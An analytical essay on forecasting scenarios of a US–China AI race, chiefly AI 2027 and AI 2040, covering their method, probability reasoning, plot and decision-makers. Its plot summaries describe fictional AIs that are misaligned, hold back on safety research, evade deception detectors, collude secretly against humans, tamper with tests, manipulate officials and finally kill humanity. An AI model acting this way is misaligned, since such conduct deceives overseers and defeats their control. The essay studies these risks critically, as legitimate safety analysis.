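# Scenario studies of a US–China race to military superintelligence, and whether transparency and public debate change the outcome

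## What is a scenario study of an AI race, and how is one made?

A scenario study is a detailed account, written or acted out, of one or more ways the future could go from stated starting conditions. Armies study possible wars this way, and intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic planners use similar methods. Since 2025, forecasters and security researchers have applied the method to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Military superintelligence is superintelligence that a state develops or uses to gain military superiority over a rival.

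The best-known study, *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a story in short dated chapters with two endings. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 the same group, a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a successor with a different purpose.

### Why a state might expect superintelligence to decide a war

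The expectation depends on AI doing AI research. Progress in AI comes partly from compute, the computing power for training and running AI, and partly from better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of the progress to each. Once AI systems can do the algorithmic research, the algorithmic half speeds up. The authors measure the speed-up with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI methods improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work yields the progress that would otherwise take a week and a half.

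Suppose one country leads another by two months, the gap in *AI 2027* by August 2027, and the leader's multiplier has reached 25. In two months, the leader does about four years of algorithmic research at the human pace. Defence officials in the story wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwar, and whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Writers on the subject call a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all the others a decisive strategic advantage.

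Nobody has observed such a lead, and there is reason to doubt that it would last, because research runs into diminishing returns. In the authors' own worked example, if human scientists would exhaust a line of progress in five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days. The leader would then stop pulling away, and the follower would catch up. The leader would also have to turn better software into working military means before that happened. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write that with superintelligence "even a narrow lead could prove decisive", but they treat a permanently self-reinforcing lead as a limiting case, not their baseline. Belief in a decisive lead can matter before any lead exists. Predd, Chessen and Smith found in *Infinite Potential* (2025)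 that participants in role-playing exercises at RAND, a US research organisation, wanted a more aggressive government response when they expected a first-mover advantage.

A country that is behind can try to catch up by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI, and whoever copies them has the AI. In *AI 2027* they fill several terabytes on secured servers, so stealing them is a large operation that the victim will probably notice. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better AI. They are often simple enough to memorise, and one well-placed spy can pass them on in conversation.

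Both countries also face the danger that their own AI is misaligned, meaning that its actual goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Before training or using a powerful system, developers could prepare a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that this particular AI is safe to train or use. That takes time, which a government in a race thinks it lacks, so there is interest in agreements to slow down. These agreements depend on verification, the means by which each party checks that the other complies. A persistent worry is a covert project, AI development that one party hides from the rest. *AI 2040* combines such an agreement with total research transparency, the proposal that nearly all frontier AI research be visible to everyone, while model weights stay secured.

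### Stories, games and matrices

Researchers study the race through written stories, tabletop exercises and analytic matrices, and each is blind to something that another can show.

A written story follows particular actors through dated events. At a branch point, the story splits into different endings depending on one choice or event. The branch point in *AI 2027* is a decision in October 2027 about an AI that some of its makers suspect is misaligned. Writing a story exposes gaps in a causal chain because the author has to decide who does what next and with which resources. It doesn't measure how likely the chain is. It also can't establish that the choice at the branch point would change the outcome in reality, because the author decides what follows from each option. Some groups hedge by writing several stories. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five, ranging from a new AI winter to an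 intelligence explosion, which the researchers chose for variety as well as plausibility.

A tabletop exercise is a role-playing game in which people act as governments, companies or AIs and make decisions turn by turn. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, runs a version that takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen its weights. The project's *About Us* page says the game starts there because it is the last moment that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Unlike a written story, the game gives every role a player to defend its interests, so if a plan depends on a rival's goodwill, the person playing that rival has reasons to refuse. But the organisers choose the opening position, a congressional staffer playing the president may not decide as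 the president would, and each session shows only one way the scenario could unfold.

To make an analytic matrix, which has no plot, the analyst picks a few uncertain questions, allows two answers to each, and describes the world each combination would produce. Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is truly racing for the frontier, which gives eight worlds (2 × 2 × 2). *AI 2027* assumes superintelligence and a racing China, so it covers at most two of the eight. A strategy suited to that scenario may waste resources in the other six.

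Researchers can also give a matrix's cells rough weights by surveying experts. For the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts to place the year 2035 on two scales: how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be, and how coherent its governance would be. They gathered 362 responses in spring 2026. More than 80% put governance in the less coherent half, while 46% expected only two or three capable actors and 54% expected dozens. Most of the respondents who gave a location live in North America, so these are the expectations of one foreign policy community. A matrix also does not show how the world would get from today to any of its cells, which is largely what we would need to know to judge whether public knowledge changes the outcome.

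### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

The method goes back to *What 2026 looks like*, an August 2021 blog post by Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He wrote a future history of 2022, wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He complained that most stories are written backwards, with the author knowing the ending and arranging events to reach it. Kokotajlo admitted that at numerous points he had kept a step that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better, and he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story.

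The forecast diverged from events less than Kokotajlo feared. More than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw AI that reasons through written intermediate steps, sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, also lists misses. The chip controls came in 2022, not 2024 as predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. Alexander praises the forecast highly, but he is a co-author of its sequel, and forecasts that turn out well attract more attention than those that do not. The post also stops before AI takes over much AI research. It is therefore decent evidence that Kokotajlo can extend trends, but weak evidence about the decisive months of a race.

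Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. He wrote the content of *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, who at the time ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student who specialises in AI chips. Alexander volunteered to rewrite their text in a livelier style.

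Kokotajlo and colleagues worked forward from the present. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and started over, "many times" in their words, until they had a version they found plausible. This produced the race ending. They added the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to depict something more hopeful from roughly the same premises.

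The authors wrote the two endings differently, which matters when comparing them. The race ending is a forecast, for which they asked what was most plausible at each step. For the slowdown, they decided in advance that humans would stay in control and looked for the most likely way to get there from the branch point. This is much closer to the backwards writing Kokotajlo had warned against. The slowdown is a guess at how the situation might still be saved, and the authors say they would not recommend it as a roadmap.

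*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work, according to its introduction. The group's *About Us* page gives different counts: more than a dozen exercises behind the scenario, over 30 runs of the game altogether, and hundreds of reviewers. Some of the difference may come from games run after the text was finished. The reviewers did not necessarily endorse the scenario, and those thanked on the page include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the current approach to AI.

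At publication, the year in the title, 2027, was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario". The authors also trust the chapters up to the end of 2026 far more than the rest, because for that period they could mostly extend straight-line trends in compute and test scores. For 2027, they thought progress to superintelligence could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

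### A recommendation told as a story

The stated goal of *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy". *AI 2040* looks similar, but Larsen and five co-authors call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In its story, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors do not expect governments to carry out the plan, but they do predict what would follow if it were carried out.

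*AI 2027* is a forecast, and it will have been wrong if 2027 looks nothing like it. *AI 2040* gives advice, so the lack of a deal in 2029 would not refute it. A critic would have to show either that the plan would break down even with government support or that there is no realistic way to get governments to adopt it.

The authors present their recommendation as a story because of a test they call scenario scrutiny. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* claims that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible, concrete story in which it makes the world better, and that many AI proposals fail this test. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests given what the others do.

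One of their examples is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. At one point in *AI 2027*, an American company cannot tell whether its best AI is misaligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can press on and risk losing control of the AI, or stop and give up its lead. The prospect of a lawsuit would resolve neither problem. A supporter of the law can answer that it targets misuse by criminals, in a future where courts still work. The authors accept that answer, which at least makes the disagreement about which future is more plausible.

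The test also exposed a fault in their own plan. They had wanted the two countries to pause before either built an AI that outperformed human programmers, but then realised that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist. They added a crash programme for verification to an earlier year of the scenario, and the discovery changed their real-world priorities.

A policy that survives the story is not necessarily a good one. The authors compare the story to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid, which a client can reasonably demand without owing the firm the contract. I think the difficulty is instead that whoever writes the story is free to make the rival reasonable.

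The question about equilibrium helps only if the writer judges the rival's interests correctly. A reader commenting on the post objects that leaders who act on ego or whim do not follow incentives at all. The authors say a story may include such behaviour as long as it makes the reasons explicit.

### Why detail costs probability

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less probable. Every added event also has to happen, and a combination of events can't be more likely than the least likely of them. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, it is about 1%. Yet people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project concedes that writing a scenario in painstaking detail can have this effect on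 the people who write it.

Independence is seldom realistic. A government that believes it is in an arms race is more likely to tolerate risk and also more likely to distrust a treaty, so those two steps tend to arrive together. At the extreme, if ten steps that are each 80% likely all stood or fell together, the whole story would be 80% likely. The general rule handles both cases by taking each step's probability given everything before it:

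P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps)

A writer who goes period by period is in effect estimating these conditional probabilities. If each of ten is 80%, their product is again 11%, with no assumption of independence. Writing forwards may help the writer estimate each probability more honestly, but the probabilities still have to be multiplied. Before *AI 2027* came out, the AI Futures Project accepted on its website that any forecast so specific "will inevitably be inaccurate", and it later advised writing many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

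The improbability of a long sequence of events is a bigger problem for a plan than for a warning. Catastrophe could happen by any of many routes. If fifty mutually exclusive stories of catastrophe each had a 1% chance, catastrophe would have a 50% chance, and showing that one story was far-fetched would barely reduce it. A plan succeeds only if every step works, except where its designers have prepared a fallback. The improbability of the sequence in *AI 2027* is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the danger it depicts, while each doubtful step in *AI 2040* directly lowers that plan's chance of success.

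## What happens in AI 2027, and what separates its two endings?

*AI 2027* follows a single story up to October 2027, then splits into two endings depending on a committee vote. In one, almost everyone dies in 2030, and in the other, people enter an age of plenty under American leadership. The vote may not explain all of the difference between them.

### The common story up to October 2027

The main actors are two fictional companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent. OpenBrain leads its American competitors by three to nine months, and DeepCent leads in China. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can do AI research, and by early 2026 its model Agent-1 has raised the progress multiplier to 1.5.

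China has too few chips to keep up. In mid-2026 it holds about 12% of the world's AI compute, much of it older or smuggled hardware, and DeepCent is about six months behind. The Chinese leader has distrusted software companies, but he now commits the state to the race. AI companies have to pool their methods, and more than 80% of new chips go to a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence prepares to steal OpenBrain's model weights. It expects only one chance before OpenBrain tightens its security, so the leadership has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

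In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027, and the model triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. China steals Agent-2's weights in February. The American president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because 40% of China's AI compute is already at Tianwan, cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

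The theft narrows the gap, but OpenBrain already has thousands of copies of Agent-2 working on a successor. In March they produce Agent-3, which programs better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Older models reason in written English, which researchers can read. Agent-3 instead feeds long lists of numbers back into itself. These lists can carry more than 1,000 times as much information, but people can't read them. Much of the slowdown ending consists of returning to reasoning in English.

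By August DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. Chinese diplomats sound out the United States about arms control, without success. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, OpenBrain alone has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. These shares come from the AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, which projected 15–20% for the largest companies by the end of 2027 and about 12% for China. China's real share has so far been smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling.

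In September OpenBrain finishes Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and raises the multiplier to 50. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, and outside a narrow range of subjects the training process could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Its goals are to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats the company's rules as an obstacle. It plans to give its successor its own goals instead of the company's.

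OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they slightly disturb its workings, as if it had been holding back, and their detectors for deceptive thinking keep going off. But the detectors also give false alarms, and the researchers have no proof. They ask the company to set Agent-4 aside and have the older Agent-3 design something more transparent. The company's leaders are interested but worry about DeepCent. In October someone leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and in the uproar the government and the company set up a joint committee to decide whether to set Agent-4 aside.

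### What a two-month lead is worth

With a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress each month as human researchers without AI help would make in 25 months. DeepCent makes 10 months' worth, so the gap grows by 15 months of human-pace progress every month. Once OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 50, a one-month pause forgoes 50 months of that progress, or more than four years, which gives a committee reason to hesitate.

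During a pause by OpenBrain, DeepCent would advance only at its own speed, so it would not gain those 50 months. AI 2027 gives no September multiplier for DeepCent, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. OpenBrain had a multiplier of 10 in June, and DeepCent has the same in August, which fits a lag of two months. In September DeepCent should be about where OpenBrain was in July, somewhere between 10 and 25. A one-month pause would then close the gap by 10 to 25 months of ordinary progress, at most half of the 50-month figure.

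Calendar time is a better guide to how long a leader can pause without losing its lead. If a follower retraces the leader's path at the leader's old speed, it needs two months to make up a two-month lag, regardless of the multipliers. With fewer chips, it would need longer. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain steps back in October and the two companies are level in December, which roughly fits this estimate.

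The multiplier also covers only the algorithmic half of AI progress, while compute keeps growing at its normal speed. If the two halves count equally, a multiplier of *m* speeds up overall progress by a factor of

(*m* + 1) / 2

For *m* = 10 this gives 5.5, close to the "about 5x" that the authors state for June. For August it gives 13 for OpenBrain and 5.5 for DeepCent, so OpenBrain's lead in overall progress grows by 7.5 months each month instead of 15.

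Diminishing returns could erode the lead too. In the story, OpenBrain is about to reach the limits of Agent-4's design in September, but its lead survives because AIs invent a new one. A real two-month lead could decide a war or disappear, depending on whether such inventions keep coming, which nobody knows.

The multipliers are guesses. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) put the multiplier at 5 for an AI that programs better than any human, 25 for one that is better than any human at every part of AI research, 250 for one that is vastly better than any human researcher, and 2,000 for superintelligence. The first figure is so low because, although they suppose that AI speeds up coding about 100-fold, researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run on a limited number of chips. They based the higher figures partly on AI researchers' survey answers about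 hypothetical situations.

They then estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, and used the multipliers to shorten those times. Their median estimate was that humans would need 95 years for the last step, to superintelligence. A multiplier of 250 cuts that to under five months, and one of 2,000 to about 17 days. But their 80% range for the human time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If AI surpasses human programmers in March 2027, as in the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, with a median of April 2028. In the race ending, it arrives in December 2027. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

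The AI Futures Project has also moved the start date later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because the project now expects smaller speed-ups along the way. A later start alone would not change the value of a lead, but smaller speed-ups would make a lead of a given number of months worth less.

### Six votes to four

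The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it risks an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. They argue that the United States could slow down without losing its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4, so that work can continue at almost full speed.

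In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, two of the ten members vote the other way on the same evidence, so the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

### The race ending

OpenBrain edits Agent-4's written rules and retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 keeps the job that matters to it, designing its successor. It builds Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering resources and removing threats. About ten human specialists, helped by weaker AIs, have to check the work of 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that think 60 times as fast as people.

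By November 2027 Agent-5 is in use and DeepCent has slipped to three months behind. The Chinese leader now wants to stop the race. He sees that the United States could use advanced AI to bring down his government, and his safety researchers have frightened him with their case that the AIs are misaligned. In the AI Futures Project's account, he offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause, and most Americans favour negotiating. When OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop while they are winning, he nods, and the race continues.

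This refusal could also have been a branch point, and arguably a better one than the October vote. By November the rival is asking for terms, so the United States could negotiate from strength, whereas slowing down in October meant giving up the lead and hoping for the best. There would still have been time, since AI 2027 places the last plausible chance of human control in December.

In 2028 Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. It convinces the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and it offers better ones. The Chinese AI does the same in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones in which AIs direct the construction of factories without the usual regulations, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Some of the output is weapons, but most of the new capacity goes into expanding production further.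 The arms race thus gives the AIs an economy that could run without people, which they had lacked.

Meanwhile the two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, running on new chips under international monitoring. Consensus-1 is supposed to help America and China flourish. Both governments accept, but it serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it. Inspectors can confirm that America has replaced its old AI with the agreed one, but this doesn't help if the agreed one is itself dangerous.

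At first, most diseases become curable and poverty ends. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons to make room for its factories.

The authors are more confident in some parts of this ending than others. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, he regards the outcome as overdetermined, and the biological weapon is just one mechanism. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs have in the story. The AIs also wait two years or more after they could have tried a coup, because the authors imagine them caring much more about certainty than speed. A less patient AI might strike earlier and fail.

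### The slowdown ending

In the ending where the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but cuts its copies off from their shared memory, so that they can no longer coordinate easily. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, giving it about five times its previous expertise in the alignment of advanced AI. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past work and get contradictory answers, which finally convince the company's leaders to shut it down.

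OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which has to reason in English again. Safer-1 has a multiplier of only 20, while Agent-4 had reached 70. It is still misaligned, because most of its training is the same. But researchers can read its reasoning, so they can catch it plotting and see how its goals are wrong. They try one training method after another, each time comparing the goals they intended with the goals they find in its reasoning. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is readable, aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

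OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. DeepCent is two months behind in October, so it should have about the multiplier of 25 that OpenBrain had in August, and for a while it is probably the faster of the two. OpenBrain makes up for this with more chips. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. Chips matter more than they once did because AIs now do all the AI research on both sides, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of compute.

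By December the two companies' AIs are about equally capable. China fears that the pooled compute will soon put the United States too far ahead to catch. It wants both countries to slow down, and considers war if it cannot get that. Diplomats discuss a halt to AI development, a merged international project and an international inspectorate. Engineers in both countries think verification could work, but neither government is convinced, neither wants to look as if it is giving in, and they reach no agreement.

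So the race resumes. In February 2028 Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent's model has 150. Measured in months of ordinary progress, the gap now grows by 50 months every month, more than three times as fast as in August. But DeepCent is also working at three quarters of OpenBrain's speed, up from two fifths. The same figures can make a rival look far behind or nearly level, which is a reason not to infer military superiority directly from them.

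Safer-3 sets out three strategies for the president: hold back and let China overtake, race ahead and overpower China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. Both countries open special zones for robot factories, much as in the race ending, and the Pentagon gets priority on the robots.

In April OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence. The safety case looks sound, but AIs wrote most of it, and the researchers know they would discover any mistake too late. Some of them beg for more time, but with DeepCent close behind, OpenBrain races ahead. The committee faced much the same choice in October, when it chose to slow down. Now there is less hard evidence of misalignment, but the AI is far more powerful.

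DeepCent, meanwhile, knew what had happened with Agent-4 and suspected that its own model was also misaligned. It felt unable to slow down, so in January it picked a quick alignment method that seemed promising but failed. In June American diplomats warn the Chinese that their new AI, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned. The Chinese suspect a trick, but they run tests that the Americans suggest and find nothing wrong. DeepCent-2 may have tampered with the tests.

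In July, DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal without telling the Chinese government. Safer-4 and the Americans would get most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 would get the rest. DeepCent-2 also would not resist if the Americans wanted to replace the Chinese government. For the public, the two AIs draft a peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 reports all of this truthfully to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese leadership only about the public treaty. Both governments agree to the treaty and begin to replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs.

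Prosperity follows, with a basic income, cures for many diseases and the end of poverty even in developing countries. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs on both sides have planned for years. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. For the Chinese leadership, the good ending is total defeat through a treaty it signed in good faith. A Chinese official who read the scenario would have some reason to refuse any agreement designed by AIs.

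### How much the vote changes

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote, October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Next American AI | Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's goals | Safer-1, weaker but readable |
| OpenBrain's share of world compute | 20% in August 2027, no pooling afterwards | 50% from November 2027 |
| DeepCent in late 2027 | Three months behind | Level |
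| Diplomacy in late 2027 | US refuses a Chinese offer to pause | Talks produce nothing |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Arms build-up | Yes, until the treaty of 2029 | Yes, until the treaty of July 2028 |
| Who bargains over the treaty | Two misaligned AIs | One aligned AI and one misaligned AI |
| Who holds power afterwards | The AIs | A committee of 10 to 20 people |
| Around 2030 | Almost everyone dies | Prosperity, a coup in China, American-led world government |

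Despite their different outcomes, both endings of AI 2027 include an arms race, secret bargaining between AIs, and a treaty under which the two countries install a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. Lifland said on AXRP that the deals are very similar, except that in the slowdown the American AIs are aligned. That difference, not the treaty, decides whether people survive, since nearly the same treaty helps to kill them in the other ending.

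The vote improves the odds that the American AI is aligned but doesn't guarantee it. It delays superintelligence by four months and leads OpenBrain to spend that time on outside researchers and a model whose reasoning they can read. If Safer-2's training had failed without anyone noticing, the American government would still have trusted a misaligned superintelligence, and the outcome would have been the same as in the race ending, a few months later.

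If alignment succeeds with probability *p* after a vote to slow down and *q* after a vote to race, then voting to slow down raises the probability of success by *p* − *q*. For the sake of the plot, AI 2027 has alignment succeed after the vote to slow down and fail after the vote to race, as if *p* were 1 and *q* were 0. Its authors don't claim the real difference is that large. Lifland said the authors' own probabilities differ, and that even in the slowdown the people in charge could not be very confident that things would go well. A reader can believe every causal link in both endings and still think the vote would have changed the outcome only one time in ten.

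The endings also differ partly because of a technical assumption about events long before the vote, that AIs stop reasoning in readable English in the spring of 2027. AI 2027 acknowledges that the first AIs to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and AI 2027 says its story would be more optimistic. OpenBrain would already have the main benefit of the slowdown. AI 2027 also says that Agent-4 could very plausibly have escaped detection, in which case there would have been no memo and, presumably, no vote.

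OpenBrain can also step back because its closest American competitors are at least three months behind and DeepCent is two months behind. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals enter 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. By the calendar arithmetic above, OpenBrain could then stop for about a month before losing its domestic lead, but the slowdown in *AI 2027* takes about three months just to get back to Agent-4's level.

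### Why the authors do not recommend the slowdown

The authors think the committee should vote to slow down, but they don't endorse much of what follows. In an appendix to *AI 2027*, they say the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and describe it as muddling through by a mixture of luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

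The slowdown ending clearly depends on luck. Researchers discover a training method that works within about three months of the vote, although AI 2027 describes alignment as still a young field in which one can find an expert to call almost any method safe. DeepCent finds a method that doesn't work, and nobody in the story can reliably tell the two apart beforehand. After Safer-2, the method also has to keep working on AIs that people can no longer fully follow. Safer-3 is even less readable, and the researchers depend on Safer-2 to understand it. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, and so on, so an undetected mistake in any model could spoil all the later ones. China also has to refrain from war while the United States openly tries to overpower it.

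The committee's members win the power struggles. By then, the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Safer-4 obeys them, which prevents an AI takeover but makes a human one possible. The AI Futures Project's summary labels this outcome a "committee takeover" and says that the committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. AI 2027 treats the arrangement as unlikely to last, because people would eventually understand how much power the committee had and demand it back. The members would then have to give it up or use their AI to end democracy. AI 2027 treats both as plausible, since some members might refuse to go along with a coup and alert Congress, while others might fear what would come out about their past if they lost control.

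The authors included the non-catastrophic ending anyway, partly as a challenge. They write that Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, seem to be aiming for something like it, and they ask the companies to publish ten pages on how they expect things to go. The authors thought catastrophe was more likely, but Lifland added on AXRP that they worried a single catastrophic ending would make them look more certain than they were.

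Lifland said he and his co-authors also tried for some time to write a better ending, in which things go well even if two or three months are not enough to solve alignment. They could not write one that seemed realistic, because a longer slowdown needed the United States and China to behave in ways the team found very hard to believe.

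## Who makes the decisive choices in AI 2027, and does public pressure affect them?

The 6–4 vote is only one of the human choices that shape the outcome of *AI 2027*. A few executives and officials make nearly all of these choices, and Congress makes none.

| Decision | Who decides | What they know | What they stand to lose | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Agent-2 from the public, January 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders | Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself | Research time, if they prepare a release | Congress, allies, the public |
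| Turn down Chinese approaches on arms control, August 2027 | The White House and its diplomats | AIs now dominate AI research, and OpenBrain says they are obedient | The lead over China | Congress, allies, the public |
| Leak the safety memo, October 2027 | One insider | The evidence against Agent-4 | Presumably a career, perhaps liberty | OpenBrain and the White House |
| Keep using Agent-4 or set it aside, October 2027 | A committee of ten | The same evidence, which is inconclusive | The lead, and much of their own power | Congress, courts, allies, the public |
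| Refuse a pause treaty, November 2027 (race ending) | The president, on the advice of OpenBrain's leaders | China offers large concessions | A lead that has grown to three months | The public, which mostly favours talks |
| Accept a treaty, July 2028 (slowdown ending) | Both governments | Washington knows about the AIs' secret bargain, Beijing does not | For Washington, outright victory; for Beijing, its own rule | Both publics, who hear only of the official treaty |

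OpenBrain describes withholding Agent-2 as responsible, and its safety team has found a danger. But the company also wants the model for its own research, and further training still brings large enough gains that a product launch can wait. Outside the scenario, according to a commentator quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew.

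OpenBrain informs the executive branch because the president is almost the only person who could stop it. According to AI 2027, Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. In April 2025, Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might have managed to keep the president uninformed as well, but at great risk. If he found out, perhaps from a whistleblower, he might seize control of the company. If he supports the company, he can waive rules and hold back its competitors. The possibility of a leak therefore influences OpenBrain months before any leak occurs, but only by leading it to inform the president.

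The people who vote in October also have a personal stake in the result. According to the AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario, both the OpenBrain leaders and the senior defence officials would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

### How secrecy shapes their judgement

In January 2027 about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do, not counting Chinese spies. Of the 200 at OpenBrain, 140 work on making AI more capable, 25 on security and monitoring, 15 on assessing dangerous capabilities and 10 on alignment. The other 10 are executives. Of the 50 government officials, 15 come from the White House and 30 from the defence and energy departments and the cybersecurity agency. Only 5 come from the AI Safety Institute, which tests models.

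A group like this is well equipped to ask how powerful the AI is and whether China can steal it, but less so to ask whether the AI is trustworthy. When the president worries about its trustworthiness in August, OpenBrain assures him that its systems have been tested extensively and are fully obedient. He has few independent experts who could tell him otherwise.

In May the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their positions. Employees who sympathise with AI safety also lose theirs, because of fears that they might become whistleblowers. AIs already do so much of the work that the departures barely slow the company, but it loses some of the people most likely to object. None of those dismissed goes to the press over the next five months, which is a little surprising since some were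 dismissed as potential whistleblowers.

One Chinese spy survives the purge and keeps passing on secrets until the summer, so Beijing learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. Congress and the American public first hear of Agent-4 in October, from the New York Times. The secrecy therefore hides more from the people who could hold OpenBrain to account than from the rival it is meant to keep out.

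America's allies also know very little. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only release outside the company as deployment, so it can use Agent-3 internally for months without telling the institute. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-4, and when the allies find out, they are furious that the US had given them obsolete models.

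Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He told Patel the idea was that a responsible company would reach human-level AI first and then use its lead to work on safety, and that publishing research would shorten that lead. He no longer expects the leading company to do this, because many people at the companies regard misalignment as a minor problem, or one they will solve as they go along. He would rather have 100 to 500 alignment experts in different organisations checking each other's work than about 10 in one isolated group.

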